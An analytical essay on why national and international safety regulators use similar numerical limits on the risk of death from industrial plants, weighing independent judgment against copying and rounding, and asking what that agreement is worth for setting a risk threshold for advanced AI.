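# Why regulators' risk limits agree: independent judgment or copying, and what the agreement is worth for an AI threshold

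## The risk limits and the claim that regulators agree on them

Safety regulators in many countries set a numerical limit on the risk of death, usually per year, that a factory, railway or power station may impose on the people who work there or live nearby. In a risk assessment, engineers calculate how often a plant is likely to fail and whom the failure would kill. If the calculated risk is above the limit, the operator has to make the plant safer or give it up.

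The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national safety regulator, set out the best-known risk limits in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), the revised edition of a 1988 document. Consultancies, international bodies and other governments use very similar limits. This agreement could come from many separate judgments or from one judgment that many people repeated, and anybody who wants to set such a limit for advanced AI needs to know which.

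### Measuring the risk from one plant

Individual risk is the chance per year that an activity kills one particular person, so an estimate has to specify who that person is. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of 1 in 20 million is uninformative because what matters is the risk to people who hang-glide.

Take an invented plant that stores liquefied gas, with a house just outside its fence. Two accidents can reach the house. A leaking pipe can start a flash fire, which happens on average once in 10,000 years and would kill an unprotected person at the house half the time. A storage tank can burst, on average once in 100,000 years, and nobody standing at the house would survive that. For someone who stood there unprotected day and night all year, the chance of death would be

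(1/10,000 × 0.5) + (1/100,000 × 1) = 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 17,000 a year.

This is the location-specific individual risk, which is the same whoever is at that spot. The woman who lives in the house faces less risk. If she spends half her hours elsewhere, and the walls halve her chance of dying when she is at home, her individual risk is 6 in 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 in 100,000, or about 1 in 67,000. Planners often prefer the location-specific measure because the person-based one requires assumptions about people's habits. Nijs Jan Duijm of the Technical University of Denmark describes this difficulty for land-use planning in his 2009 report for the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*. The Netherlands and Flanders use the location-specific measure, which appears on a map as contour lines around the plant.

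A worker's risk figure covers more hazards than a neighbour's. *Risk Criteria* (2007), a paper for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries by Steve Lewis, a consultant at Risktec Solutions, counts falls, drowning and road or air travel towards a worker's risk, along with fires and toxic leaks. A neighbour's figure usually covers only accidents whose effects reach beyond the site.

Neither kind of individual risk measures how many people one accident would kill. Suppose the pipe fire would typically kill one neighbour and the tank burst would kill five. Then a school opens further down the road, beyond the reach of the fire but within reach of the burst, which would now kill 100. The woman in the first house is as safe as before, but the school has raised the societal risk, which is the chance per year of accidents that kill many people at once.

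Regulators draw societal risk as a curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Before the school opened, the plant's curve was at 11 in 100,000 for one death or more, since both accidents count, then fell to 1 in 100,000 from two deaths to five, where it ended. With the school open, that lower step extends to 100 deaths. An FN line is a limit drawn on the same graph, and the plant's curve has to stay below it. Duijm describes one that starts at 1 in 1,000 a year for a single death and falls by a factor of 100 each time the number of deaths grows tenfold. At five deaths the limit is 4 in 100,000, so the plant passed before the school opened. At 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million, which the plant now exceeds by a factor of 100.

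The steepness of the line is a value judgment. If F fell tenfold for every tenfold rise in N, one accident with 100 deaths would count the same as 100 accidents with one death each. A steeper line reflects an extra aversion to large accidents. HSE thought people had this aversion, partly because a large accident causes local disruption and raises questions of public accountability that scattered deaths do not.

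### Two limits and the band between them

HSE's scheme has an upper limit, above which an activity is not allowed except in extraordinary circumstances, and a lower limit, below which the regulator does not normally ask for further precautions. An operator whose risk falls between the two, in the tolerability band, may carry on if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British law this means that the operator must keep paying for safety until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Just below the upper limit, HSE expected considerable effort even for a marginal gain, while near the bottom of the band any spending might not be worthwhile.

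Suppose an automatic valve at the invented plant would halve the frequency of the pipe fire for the 25 years the plant will run. That would save 0.00005 deaths a year, or 0.00125 over the plant's life. If the valve costs £5,000, the operator pays £4 million for each death averted. If it costs £200,000, the figure is £160 million. Lewis gives about £6 million as typical of the British offshore industry when he wrote. By that standard, the operator would have to fit the £5,000 valve but not the £200,000 one. He also warns against relying on such calculations, because risk estimates vary a good deal between studies, and says they should support an engineering argument rather than replace it.

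The operator of a plant inside the band must still look for further precautions and either adopt them or show why they are not reasonably practicable. The band only determines which test applies. Lewis calls it a common misconception that being inside the band is enough.

In 1992 HSE distinguished "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it properly, and keep trying to reduce it. They accept a risk when they will take it "pretty well as it is". A risk between the upper and lower limits is therefore tolerable at best, and HSE uses the phrase "broadly acceptable" only below the lower limit. So the upper limit did not mean that British society finds a risk of that size acceptable, and HSE expected most plants to run below it, many of them far below. *Risk acceptance criteria*, a set of slides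 by Haugen and Rausand for engineering students in Norway, teaches the same distinction in nearly the same words.

### The three numbers

HSE's upper limit for workers is a yearly individual risk of 1 in 1,000, a figure it took from the most dangerous ordinary jobs in Britain. It set the upper limit for a member of the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 from any one large industrial plant. It set the lower limit at 1 in a million, where a risk adds very little to those that everyone runs anyway. HSE offered the two upper limits for any industry, including nuclear.

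Figures this small are hard to picture, and HSE printed a table of familiar dangers to help. The limits are set beside them here.

| Chance of death per year | HSE's comparison | Limit at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | |
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in high-risk groups within risky industries such as mining | Upper limit, workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accident | Upper limit, public |
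| 1 in 100,000 | Accident at work in the very safest parts of industry | |
| 1 in 1 million | Fire or explosion from gas at home | Lower limit |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | |

HSE described the entries as approximate averages. They are for Britain around 1990, when more than 5,000 people a year died on the roads. The lower limit is about the risk of electrocution at home, which then killed about 40 people a year. HSE illustrated it with a pound of sugar, which holds roughly a million grains. The lower limit is the chance of picking out one particular grain.

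The limits can also be compared with the chance of dying from any cause. A British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year. A job at the workers' limit would have slightly more than doubled that chance. A plant at the public's limit would have raised it by about a tenth, and one at the lower limit by about a thousandth. Over a lifetime, the risks add up. Forty years of work at 1 in 1,000 a year carries a roughly 4% chance of being killed by the job, and living next to a plant at 1 in 10,000 a year for seventy years carries a 0.7% chance of being killed by the plant.

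These comparisons show how large a risk is, but not whether anyone should have to bear it. A driver benefits from the road and has some control over the danger, whereas the woman beside the gas plant may get nothing from the plant. HSE observed that people want risks imposed by others reduced to very low levels compared with the ones they choose, and that two hazards with the same probability of death can mean different things to the same person. It concluded in 1992 that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

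### The claim of agreement

Lewis gives upper limits on individual risk of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, which he says "are generally accepted internationally", and a lower limit of 1 in a million for both groups. But he found no common standard for societal risk, where the upper FN lines that regulators use differ by a factor of more than 100. He thought the 1 in 1,000 limit rather lenient for most modern facilities, and noted that companies often set limits up to ten times stricter for new designs.

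The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for ships, has guidelines on Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), a procedure for weighing the risks and costs of a proposed rule. The second revision of those guidelines sets an upper limit on individual risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers and people ashore, and a lower limit of 1 in a million for all of them. In 2024 Germany and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify ships, proposed many amendments in *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines*. The amendments would have raised the sum worth spending to avert one death from $3 million to $8.7 million, based on newer economic data, but left the limits on individual risk unchanged. The IMO's committees have since approved a third revision, as IACS noted in *Proposals for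 increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026).

The government example is the Danish report, for which Duijm reviewed practice in seven other European countries, Britain among them. He concluded that European practice had converged towards consensus, and the figure he named for the general population was a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million. (The report's preface adds that its conclusions are not necessarily the views of the Danish agencies that commissioned it.)

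Lewis and Duijm wrote within two years of each other, and each reported broad agreement on how much risk a plant may impose on the public. However, the maximums they gave differ by a factor of 100. Both mention 1 in a million, but Lewis uses it as the lower limit, at which an operator can stop reducing risk, while Duijm uses it as the upper limit. Duijm set no lower limit because he held that operators should always reduce risk as far as is reasonable. Someone who counted the documents that mention 1 in a million would wrongly conclude that the two agree.

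The limits give different results for the house beside the gas plant. On Lewis's figures, the woman's individual risk of 1.5 in 100,000 is within the tolerability band, and the plant may operate if its owner can show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. If Duijm's figure is read as a limit on location-specific risk, the house's risk of 6 in 100,000 is 60 times the limit. The choice of measure does not explain this difference away, because location-specific risk assumes that somebody is always there and never sheltered. It is therefore higher than the risk to a real resident, and the same number is a stricter limit when a country applies it to the place.

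There is some evidence that the British scheme, at least, has wide support. HSE extended it from nuclear power to all its work in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in final form in 2001 after a public consultation. HSE received more than 150 responses, most of them generally favourable, and reported that they accepted the framework as universally applicable and named no area where the proposed limits would cause difficulty. People who answer a regulator's consultation are seldom a cross-section of the public, though, and these were commenting on numbers HSE had already proposed. Their answers show that the limits were workable and met little objection, but not whether the same people would have arrived at 1 in 10,000 on their own.

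The same doubt applies to the longer list of bodies that use the numbers. Suppose somebody proposes that no developer of advanced AI may expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and defends the figure by pointing to HSE, the IMO and the consultants who advise the oil industry. If each of them reached the number independently, from its own facts and its own view of what people should have to bear, their agreement is a good reason to start from it. If the IMO and the consultants took the number from HSE, the proposer has only one judgment, which British officials made with mines, chemical works and nuclear reactors in mind, and has to show that it suits AI. The list of names would be the same in either case, so the question is how many of these bodies reached the number independently.

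## Three explanations for the agreement

Regulators could have arrived at the same risk limits in three ways. Each may have weighed the dangers independently and reached a similar conclusion. They may have copied the numbers from one another. Or they may all have looked at similar accident statistics and rounded to a power of ten, so that the numbers match without any copying. The explanation may differ from one limit to another, since a government could copy another regulator's limit for workers but work out its own for people who live near a plant.

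### Independent judgment

People ignore some risks, refuse others, and accept many more because the benefit seems worth it. HSE argued in 2001 that its scheme applies much the same tests as people do in everyday life, with one limit for the risks they ignore and another for those they refuse. A regulator elsewhere that based its rules on the same habits could end up with a similar scheme without having heard of the British one.

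HSE also cited research finding that regulators reason in three basic ways. Some hold that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, which leads to a fixed maximum risk. Some compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Others require the best available technology whatever the circumstances. The British scheme combines all three by setting a fixed maximum risk, weighing costs below it, and requiring good practice throughout. If regulators under different laws combine the same approaches, they may well produce similar schemes.

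This explains why there are two limits better than it explains where they are set. HSE did, though, have an argument for the lower limit. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, and a plant at the lower limit adds one ten-thousandth of that. Using gas or electricity, or travelling by air, adds about as much or more. Any country where people live about as long and use the same conveniences could make the same argument.

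HSE was less sure of the upper limits. It wrote that it had no criterion for them as widely applicable as 1 in a million, because a risk can be unacceptable for its effect on society even when the risk to each individual is small. It also gave no calculation for the factor of ten between the workers' limit and the public's. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review of risk limits by two specialists at the consultancy DNV GL, gives the usual reason for treating the two groups differently, which is that a ship's crew earn their living from the ship, while people near the port get little or nothing from it. That is a good reason for a stricter public limit, but it would justify a factor of three or thirty just as well.

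The best evidence that people outside HSE shared its judgment is the favourable response to its consultation. But some respondents were unsure whether the document told firms what to do or only explained how HSE made its own decisions, and HSE also felt it had to dispel an impression that it was moving away from assessing risks. It changed the text on both points. People who raised these problems would probably also have objected to a number they thought badly wrong.

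However, people have little reason to object to a limit that constrains hardly anybody. HSE remarked that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. The workers' limit was therefore about 13 times the average risk in the most dangerous of these sectors and nearly 400 times the risk in services. Some small groups of workers face much higher risks than these averages, but few firms employ them. Most of the same firms could also have met a limit of 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000, and would have had as little reason to object if HSE had proposed either.

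Two other remarks by HSE seem to conflict with the idea that each country made its own judgment. HSE wrote that the upper limits "reflect agreements reached at international level", so the respondents were commenting on numbers that British officials had not worked out entirely alone. It also observed that one society may tolerate what another finds unacceptable, and that people may tolerate different risks in war and in peace. If that is right, it would be surprising for many countries to reach identical limits independently.

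Independent judgment would be easiest to recognise if bodies that reason from different principles reached the same number. Spouge and Skjong's review for the European Maritime Safety Agency describes several such principles. French rail rules require any new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, aims to keep the number of accidents from rising as traffic grows. But neither principle requires a yearly limit on individual risk, and the review's table of such limits has a blank entry for European air traffic management.

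The rest of that table gives little evidence of wide convergence on the public's upper limit. Each of its 18 entries covers an industry or an industry in one country, and five put the limit at 1 in 10,000. Four of those are British, and the fifth is the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body that recommends limits on radiation doses. The Netherlands, Flanders and Hong Kong set yearly limits 10 or 100 times stricter for people near chemical plants. Spouge and Skjong attribute part of such differences to national laws, which treat the duty to keep reducing risk differently. They concluded that other countries had adopted some British criteria but that the general pattern was "one of difference rather than commonality".

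### Borrowing

Suppose an official in a ministry that has never set a risk limit has to write one for gas plants. She could collect accident statistics, commission a survey of what risks people will accept, publish a draft and defend a number of her own. Or she could look up HSE's limit in an afternoon. Copying it would also protect her. If a fire later kills somebody beside a plant that met the limit, she will have to explain why she chose 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 30,000, and it will be easier to say that Britain uses that limit than to justify a number of her own.

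Political scientists call this policy transfer. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines it as using knowledge about policies, institutions and ideas from one political setting to develop those of another. *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research* (Benson and Jordan, 2011), a later review of the field, lists the motives that researchers have found, including public disquiet and a belief that current policy has failed. It also lists uncertainty and the need to make a decision look legitimate, and the official has at least these two.

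Benson and Jordan also describe obstacles to policy transfer. A policy may be too complicated to move, past decisions may limit a government's options, or the government may lack the money and expertise to run the policy. Few of these obstacles hinder the transfer of a number. A foreign ministry cannot import the British case law behind the duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, but it can easily write "1 in 10,000" in a guidance document. So one would expect the numbers to spread more widely than the reasoning and law that came with them.

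The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) make a similar argument in *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article. They argue that organisations in an established field become more alike through coercive, mimetic and normative processes. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure is the tendency to copy others when nobody is sure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professionals who move between employers and bring the same ideas with them. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, describes WNET, a New York public television station that DiMaggio and Powell studied after the government cut its funding. The station was under coercive pressure because it depended on politicians and could not risk upsetting them. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down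 structure, and it ended up looking like any other broadcaster.

Coercion is the simplest of the three explanations in safety regulation. Spouge and Skjong report that all British industries use HSE's individual risk limits. London Underground's limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million therefore add no evidence beyond HSE's, because an operator that works under a regulator's limits has not judged them independently.

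A body can adopt another body's number in several ways even when no law requires it to, and citation is the easiest to see. HSE published its reasoning partly so that other regulators would know it and decisions would become more consistent, though it added that consistency did not mean uniformity. Many respondents to its consultation said they wanted to emulate its approach in their own firms, which HSE welcomed as long as they allowed for the different context in which a regulator works. HSE also called the limits guidelines to interpret with common sense, but a number is easy to quote without such conditions.

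Consultants carry risk limits from one client to another. DiMaggio and Powell wrote that consulting firms spread a few models of organisation across the United States. A consultant who has prepared a safety case for one oil company will probably offer the same limits to the next. Comparing limits across industries can also make a borrowed limit look independently confirmed. When Spouge and Skjong compared the International Maritime Organization's limits on individual risk with those of other industries, they found that it already used HSE's, and concluded that practice elsewhere gave no basis for improving them. This was a reasonable answer to their client's question, but limits taken from HSE will always match HSE's, so the review is not separate evidence for the limit of 1 in 10,000.

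The influence of shared committee members and shared training is harder to trace. An engineer who has sat on a British advisory committee and then joins an international one already knows which numbers are considered respectable and may propose them without citing a source. The Norwegian students whose slides repeat HSE's distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk will take it to the companies and agencies that employ them. Similarly, if a standard risk report has a table with the limits already filled in, a client with no limits of its own may adopt them by leaving the table unchanged.

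How much a borrower's agreement is worth depends partly on how much thought went into the borrowing. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, distinguish three mechanisms. In learning, policymakers respond to the success or failure of a policy elsewhere. In competition, they respond to rivals for the same resources, as a country might if it feared that a stricter limit would drive chemical plants to its neighbors. In emulation, they adopt a policy because having it seems appropriate.

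Learning from another country's risk limit is difficult because its results are hard to observe. If a plant exposes 1,000 people to a risk of death exactly at the public's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and deaths come one at a time, it will kill one of them every ten years on average. The chance of ten years with no deaths is 37%. If the true risk is five times lower, that chance is 82%. A foreign regulator who watched the plant for ten years and saw no deaths could hardly tell the two cases apart, let alone decide whether the limit was a good one.

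A limit is properly tested only when it rules something out. Dutch authorities once tried to apply their FN line for industrial plants to the risk Schiphol airport poses to people nearby, and the airport greatly exceeded the line. Spouge and Skjong concluded that the line did not suit airports, rather than that the airport was unacceptable. Upper limits on individual risk seldom get such a test because few activities come near them, so a regulator could copy one that suits its circumstances badly and never find out.

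Some borrowers do think carefully. Aydin (2023), in *Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad*, describes how Chilean officials became worried about collusion between businesses in the early to mid-2000s. They studied how leniency for firms and criminal penalties had worked in other countries and adapted both to Chilean conditions. But they looked mainly at the United States and a few other rich countries. Aydin suggests that ideas about which countries are successful or of high status may bias this kind of learning. If safety regulators behave the same way, several of them could study the evidence conscientiously and still all rely on Britain's example.

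The research makes borrowing plausible but does not show that any particular regulator borrowed its limit. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, points out that DiMaggio and Powell did not intend to claim that pressures towards similarity outweigh pressures towards difference. There is also little hard evidence on how much consultants shape policy, and *Policy Consultancy in Comparative Perspective* begins by noting that empirical studies of the subject are scarce and contain few numbers. Showing that a government copied its limit requires evidence from that government's documents.

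### Counting related cases

Anthropologists faced the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study comparing customs across several hundred peoples. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If one people had learned a custom from another, or both had inherited it from common ancestors, Tylor had in effect counted one case twice. This became known as Galton's problem.

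*Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents*, a paper on statistical studies of cultural traits, explains that researchers who ignore borrowing and common descent overstate how much independent information they have, and so find relationships between unrelated customs. For example, if 30 neighbouring peoples happen to have the same type of house and the same type of song, counting them as 30 separate cases will make the two seem related, although they may have come together only once.

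One risk limit can be borrowed from another, as when a ministry takes its limit from HSE's document. Limits can also share a common source, as when two oil companies' limits both go back to the same consultant's manual, though the companies may never have seen each other's documents. A list of the organizations that use a limit doesn't show whether they borrowed it, took it from a common source, or arrived at it separately.

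Researchers still treat countries as independent cases, even though the problem is well known. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed the 100 most-cited cross-national studies of economic development and values and found that few controlled for links between nations. In their simulations, most of the usual methods for doing so were also inadequate. If published economists and psychologists often make this mistake, an engineer who compiles a table of risk limits for a client is unlikely to do better, and the client may not have asked for such controls.

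One remedy in anthropology was to group closely related cultures and pick one from each group. George Peter Murdock and Douglas White used it to reduce a list of about 1,200 peoples to a sample of 186. The equivalent here would be to group regulators that took their numbers from the same chain of documents and count one judgment per chain. This would slightly undercount the judgment of regulators that checked a borrowed number before adopting it.

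### Shared starting points

Two regulators can also publish the same number without copying each other or agreeing about values, because they start from nearly the same death rates. Safety officials in most industrial countries can look up how many people die at work, on the roads and at home, and the rates are often similar. Spouge and Skjong write that bodies often set individual risk limits by reference to the risks that people already accept from other industries.

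Regulators then round their limits to a power of ten. The British figures for farming, mining and construction all round to 1 in 10,000. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the halfway point between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 32,000. If one regulator thought the right limit was 1 in 4,000 and another thought it was 1 in 30,000, both would publish 1 in 10,000, although their opinions differ by a factor of 7.5.

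Rounding also leaves few numbers to choose from. Suppose two bodies each pick at random from five equally likely powers of ten, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Of the 25 possible pairs of choices, five match exactly and eight are one step apart, because there are four neighbouring pairs of numbers and either body can have the higher one. The two bodies would therefore pick the same number 20% of the time and come within a factor of ten of each other 52% of the time, purely by chance.

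If regulators also used figures such as 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000, the same range would contain 13 numbers, and an exact match would happen about 8% of the time.

Similar accident statistics raise the odds of agreement further, because a regulator who starts from rates like Britain's is unlikely to consider all five powers of ten equally plausible. Suppose each body has a 50% chance of choosing 1 in 10,000, a 20% chance each of choosing 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and a 5% chance of choosing each of the two strictest limits. Two bodies choosing independently would then pick the same limit 34% of the time and be within a factor of ten of each other 76% of the time.

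Chance becomes a poor explanation when many bodies agree or when they agree on several numbers. If five bodies each picked at random from five equally likely numbers, the chance that they would all pick the same one is 1 in 625. Matching the whole British scheme by chance is less likely than matching one number. There are ten ways to choose different numbers from the five powers of ten for the workers' limit, the public's limit and the lower limit, in descending order. Two bodies choosing among these at random would match 10% of the time, and four would all match only 0.1% of the time. So coincidence could easily explain why Flanders and Hong Kong share a limit of 1 in 100,000, but not why a string of organisations have all three of HSE's numbers.

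The accident statistics also don't determine the limit by themselves. If HSE had started from the 1999/2000 averages for whole industries instead of high-risk groups within them, rounding would have given a limit of 1 in 10,000 for workers, which is ten times stricter. Another body with a limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers must have made the same choice or adopted HSE's. HSE also kept its limit in 2001, even though it reported that most British industries did much better, which suggests that precedent had become part of the reason for it.

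### Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation leads one to expect different things in the documents.

| Test | Independent judgment | Borrowing | Shared starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation on record | The body's own facts and values lead to the number | No derivation, or one that the body wrote later | Accident statistics, then rounding |
| Named source | Other bodies appear only for comparison | An earlier document is the source of the number | The same statistics appear in several documents |
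| Wording and oddities | Different terms and units | The same phrases, unusual figures or omissions | The same round numbers in different words |
| No template available | Limits still agree | Limits scatter, or nobody sets one | Limits agree where the accident records are similar |

The strongest evidence for independent judgment is a body's own reasoning from facts or values to a number. The number has to depend on that reasoning. If different accident rates or a different view of fairness would have led to the same number, the number probably came first. Dates also matter, because officials can write a justification after choosing a limit on other grounds. Some records will give mixed evidence. HSE wrote, in one sentence, that its upper limits came from the activities most difficult to control and that they reflected international agreements. The British and Dutch files have to be read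 closely to see how much of the reasoning each government did itself.

The best evidence of borrowing is a named source. For example, Spouge and Skjong identify the maritime limits on individual risk as HSE's. A missing citation is much weaker evidence of independence, because guidance documents often have no references and a number that everybody in a profession knows does not seem to need one. A citation can also mislead, since an agency that did its own analysis may cite HSE afterwards to reassure its minister.

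Two students who make the same strange error in an exam probably did not work separately, though two who give the same right answer may have. Distinctive wording shared by two regulators is evidence of copying for the same reason. Powers of ten are poor evidence because everybody uses them. British railways, according to Spouge and Skjong, have an upper limit of 1.038 deaths and weighted injuries per 100 million passenger-kilometres. If another country's railway had the same limit, nobody would put it down to chance or a common sense of justice. When the limits are round numbers, evidence of copying has to come from the surrounding text, such as a distinctive phrase, a definition of who counts as the public, or an exception that makes sense only in the country where it began.

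The remaining test is what regulators did when they had no accepted number to copy, and societal risk comes closest to that case. Lewis found no common standard for it, and eight years later Spouge and Skjong still found no consistency in the range, slope or level of the FN lines. At 100 deaths, the Dutch line for chemical plants is at 1 in 10 million a year, the Flemish line at 1 in a million and the Hong Kong line at 1 in 100,000. If regulators tend to reach the same answers by their own reasoning, it is odd that they did not do so here. Spouge and Skjong thought such differences were to be expected, because activities differ in their benefits to society. That may explain why a road tunnel and a refinery have different lines, but it explains less well why three governments have different lines for the same industry.

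Setting a limit on societal risk is also harder than setting one on individual risk, because regulators must make a further value judgment about the slope of the line. They might therefore agree on individual risk and disagree on societal risk even if none of them had copied another. A fairer test would use only the limits on individual risk and identify which bodies set theirs before they could have read anyone else's.

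## Where the British numbers came from

HSE first published its limits in February 1988. British engineers and radiation scientists had been proposing numbers for an acceptable risk of death since the early 1970s, and HSE knew their work and took advice from some of the organisations they belonged to. Its scheme therefore comes partly from its own reasoning and partly from earlier proposals, and the mix differs between the workers' limit, the public's limit and the lower limit.

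### Deaths per 100 million hours

In the 1960s chemical plants grew larger and began to run at higher temperatures and pressures. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, had one or two dangerous incidents and concluded that it could no longer rely on learning from past accidents. Its engineers began to search each new design for hazards and remove the ones they considered serious. But *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, which Bulloch presented to a symposium of chemical engineers in Manchester in April 1974, explains that the outcome depended on who did the searching. ICI needed a numerical criterion to treat hazards consistently.

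The company measured danger by the fatal accident frequency rate, the number of deaths for every 100 million hours that people spend on an activity. A few years later, Gibson's *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, from the same division of ICI, assumed that a man works 2,500 hours a year for 40 years, or 100,000 hours in all. A thousand such men work 100 million hours between them, so a rate of 4 means that accidents at work will kill four of them before they retire.

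One worker's yearly risk is the rate times the hours worked in a year, divided by 100 million. At 2,500 hours a year, a rate of 4 gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. Bulloch and Gibson both printed the rates below, and the yearly risks are calculated from them.

| Occupation | Deaths per 100 million hours | Risk per year at 2,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | 3.5 | 1 in 11,000 |
| British industry as a whole | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
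| Steel | 8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Fishing | 35 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Coal mining | 40 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Railway shunters | 45 | 1 in 900 |
| Construction workers | 67 | 1 in 600 |

Bulloch took these rates from a paper that F. D. Sowby gave at a 1964 symposium on the transport of radioactive material. So the chemical industry got its first figures for comparing risks through work on radiation safety.

In 1971 T. A. Kletz, also of ICI, recommended that no single hazard should expose a worker to more than about a tenth of the chemical industry's rate, or 0.4 in round figures. ICI's Mond Division later limited the combined risk from all the chemical hazards of a job. According to Bulloch, nobody on a new plant was to run a greater risk than the average ICI employee had run in the company's safest ten consecutive years. About half of ICI's deaths came from falls, road accidents and other everyday causes,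 which calculations about reactors and pipes could not prevent. So the division limited the risk from explosions, gassings and the like to half of the ten-year average. Gibson gave the limit as a rate of 2, which is 1 in 20,000 a year.

This is a derivation, because a worse accident record would have produced a higher limit. It also depends on a judgment that ICI's past was a good enough standard. Gibson called the choice of 2 subjective and defended it by saying that the company's record was good and that its employees ran fairly low risks compared with others in daily life.

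Bulloch tried the method on an invented plant where chlorine and another gas would detonate if the mixture contained too much chlorine. From his figures for faulty valves, blocked pipes and a shutdown system that sometimes failed, he calculated that a detonation would happen about once in 14 years. Each of four operators would be on shift for a quarter of the detonations and near the reactor for a sixth of those, and one detonation in 20 would kill a man near the reactor. An operator's risk of being killed was therefore 0.071 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/20, or about 1 in 6,800 a year. That is a rate of nearly 7, more than three times the limit that Gibson gave. A better shutdown system costing £2,000 cut the rate to 0.45.

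ICI's limit worked like the lower limit that HSE later set for workers, but was 50 times more lenient. Gibson wrote that any risk below a rate of 2 was socially acceptable, but that a risk above it might still be worth running for its benefits. Designers could stop at the limit, and compared costs with benefits only if they could not reach it. HSE's operators, by contrast, must weigh costs even when the risk is below the upper limit.

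ICI had no accident record to start from for people outside its plants, because industrial accidents had killed so few of them. Bulloch looked instead at natural dangers, such as lightning in Britain (1 in 10 million a year) and floods in the United States (about 2 in a million). He described his conclusions as "far from finalised" and appealed to other responsible bodies to join the debate. Gibson thought a rate between 0.001 and 0.02 ought to cause little public concern. For somebody exposed all day and all year, that is between 1 in 11 million and 1 in 570,000 a year. He ended by asking his audience how to choose a figure.

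### The committee after Flixborough

In June 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, in the north of England, and released a cloud of cyclohexane that exploded. The explosion killed 28 people on the site, injured 36 outside it and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to Williams (1992). That October the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, appointed an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Its chairman, Bryan Harvey, had warned about large chemical plants in the late 1960s as Chief Inspector of Factories, according to Sirrs (2016), *Health and Safety in the British Regulatory State, 1961–2001*. The committee's terms of reference, recorded in Hansard (1974), the record of Parliament, excluded nuclear installations.

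The committee's first report, in 1976, included the figure of 1 in 10,000 a year. According to Helsby and White's *Criteria for Use in the Assessment and Control of Major Hazards*, this was the chance of a plant having a serious accident that caused death or injury, and the committee thought it "might perhaps be regarded as just on the borderline of acceptability". HSE's limit for the public looks similar but applies to the chance that one particular person dies, which is much smaller because most accidents will miss any given neighbour.

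Helsby and White, consultants who wrote for plant operators in the mid-1980s, show how large the difference is. For illustration, they divided the land around a plant into twelve equal sectors, assumed that the wind was equally likely to carry a gas cloud into any of them, and gave a person in its path a 1 in 10 chance of dying. On those assumptions, a plant with one serious release every 10,000 years exposes each neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million a year. That is more than 100 times below HSE's limit for the public, although the release frequency and the limit are both "1 in 10,000". They also noticed that the committee had not made clear whether it meant the danger to operators or to neighbours, and thought it should have meant operators.

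Helsby and White made their own calculation of the risk to a plant's neighbours, starting from the risk to its operators. They repeated ICI's argument, halving an industry rate of about 4 deaths per 100 million hours to get 2 for special hazards, and called the result acceptable to plant operators "(and trade unions)". They gave no evidence that any union had agreed to it. Gibson had called the figure subjective, but they used it as a criterion. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it gave an accident frequency of 1.75 in 10,000, which they said was in line with the committee's figure. With the same twelve sectors and the same 1 in 10 chance of death, the risk to a neighbour came to about 1.5 in a million.

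They then asked whether a neighbour would accept that, and found a consensus in the literature that people ignore a risk of 1 in a million when they make decisions. The result seems to connect the workers' record with public opinion, but this depends on the assumptions. If the gas killed half the people it reached, the same plant would expose its neighbours to a risk of 7 in a million.

### Radiation protection and 1 in a million

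Helsby and White cited four publications for that consensus, and three of them were about radiation. Two of these were the ICRP's 1977 recommendations and the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's 1976 report on nuclear power. The third was a report by the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), the British government's adviser on radiation. The fourth publication was a 1978 book on the environment by Lord Ashby.

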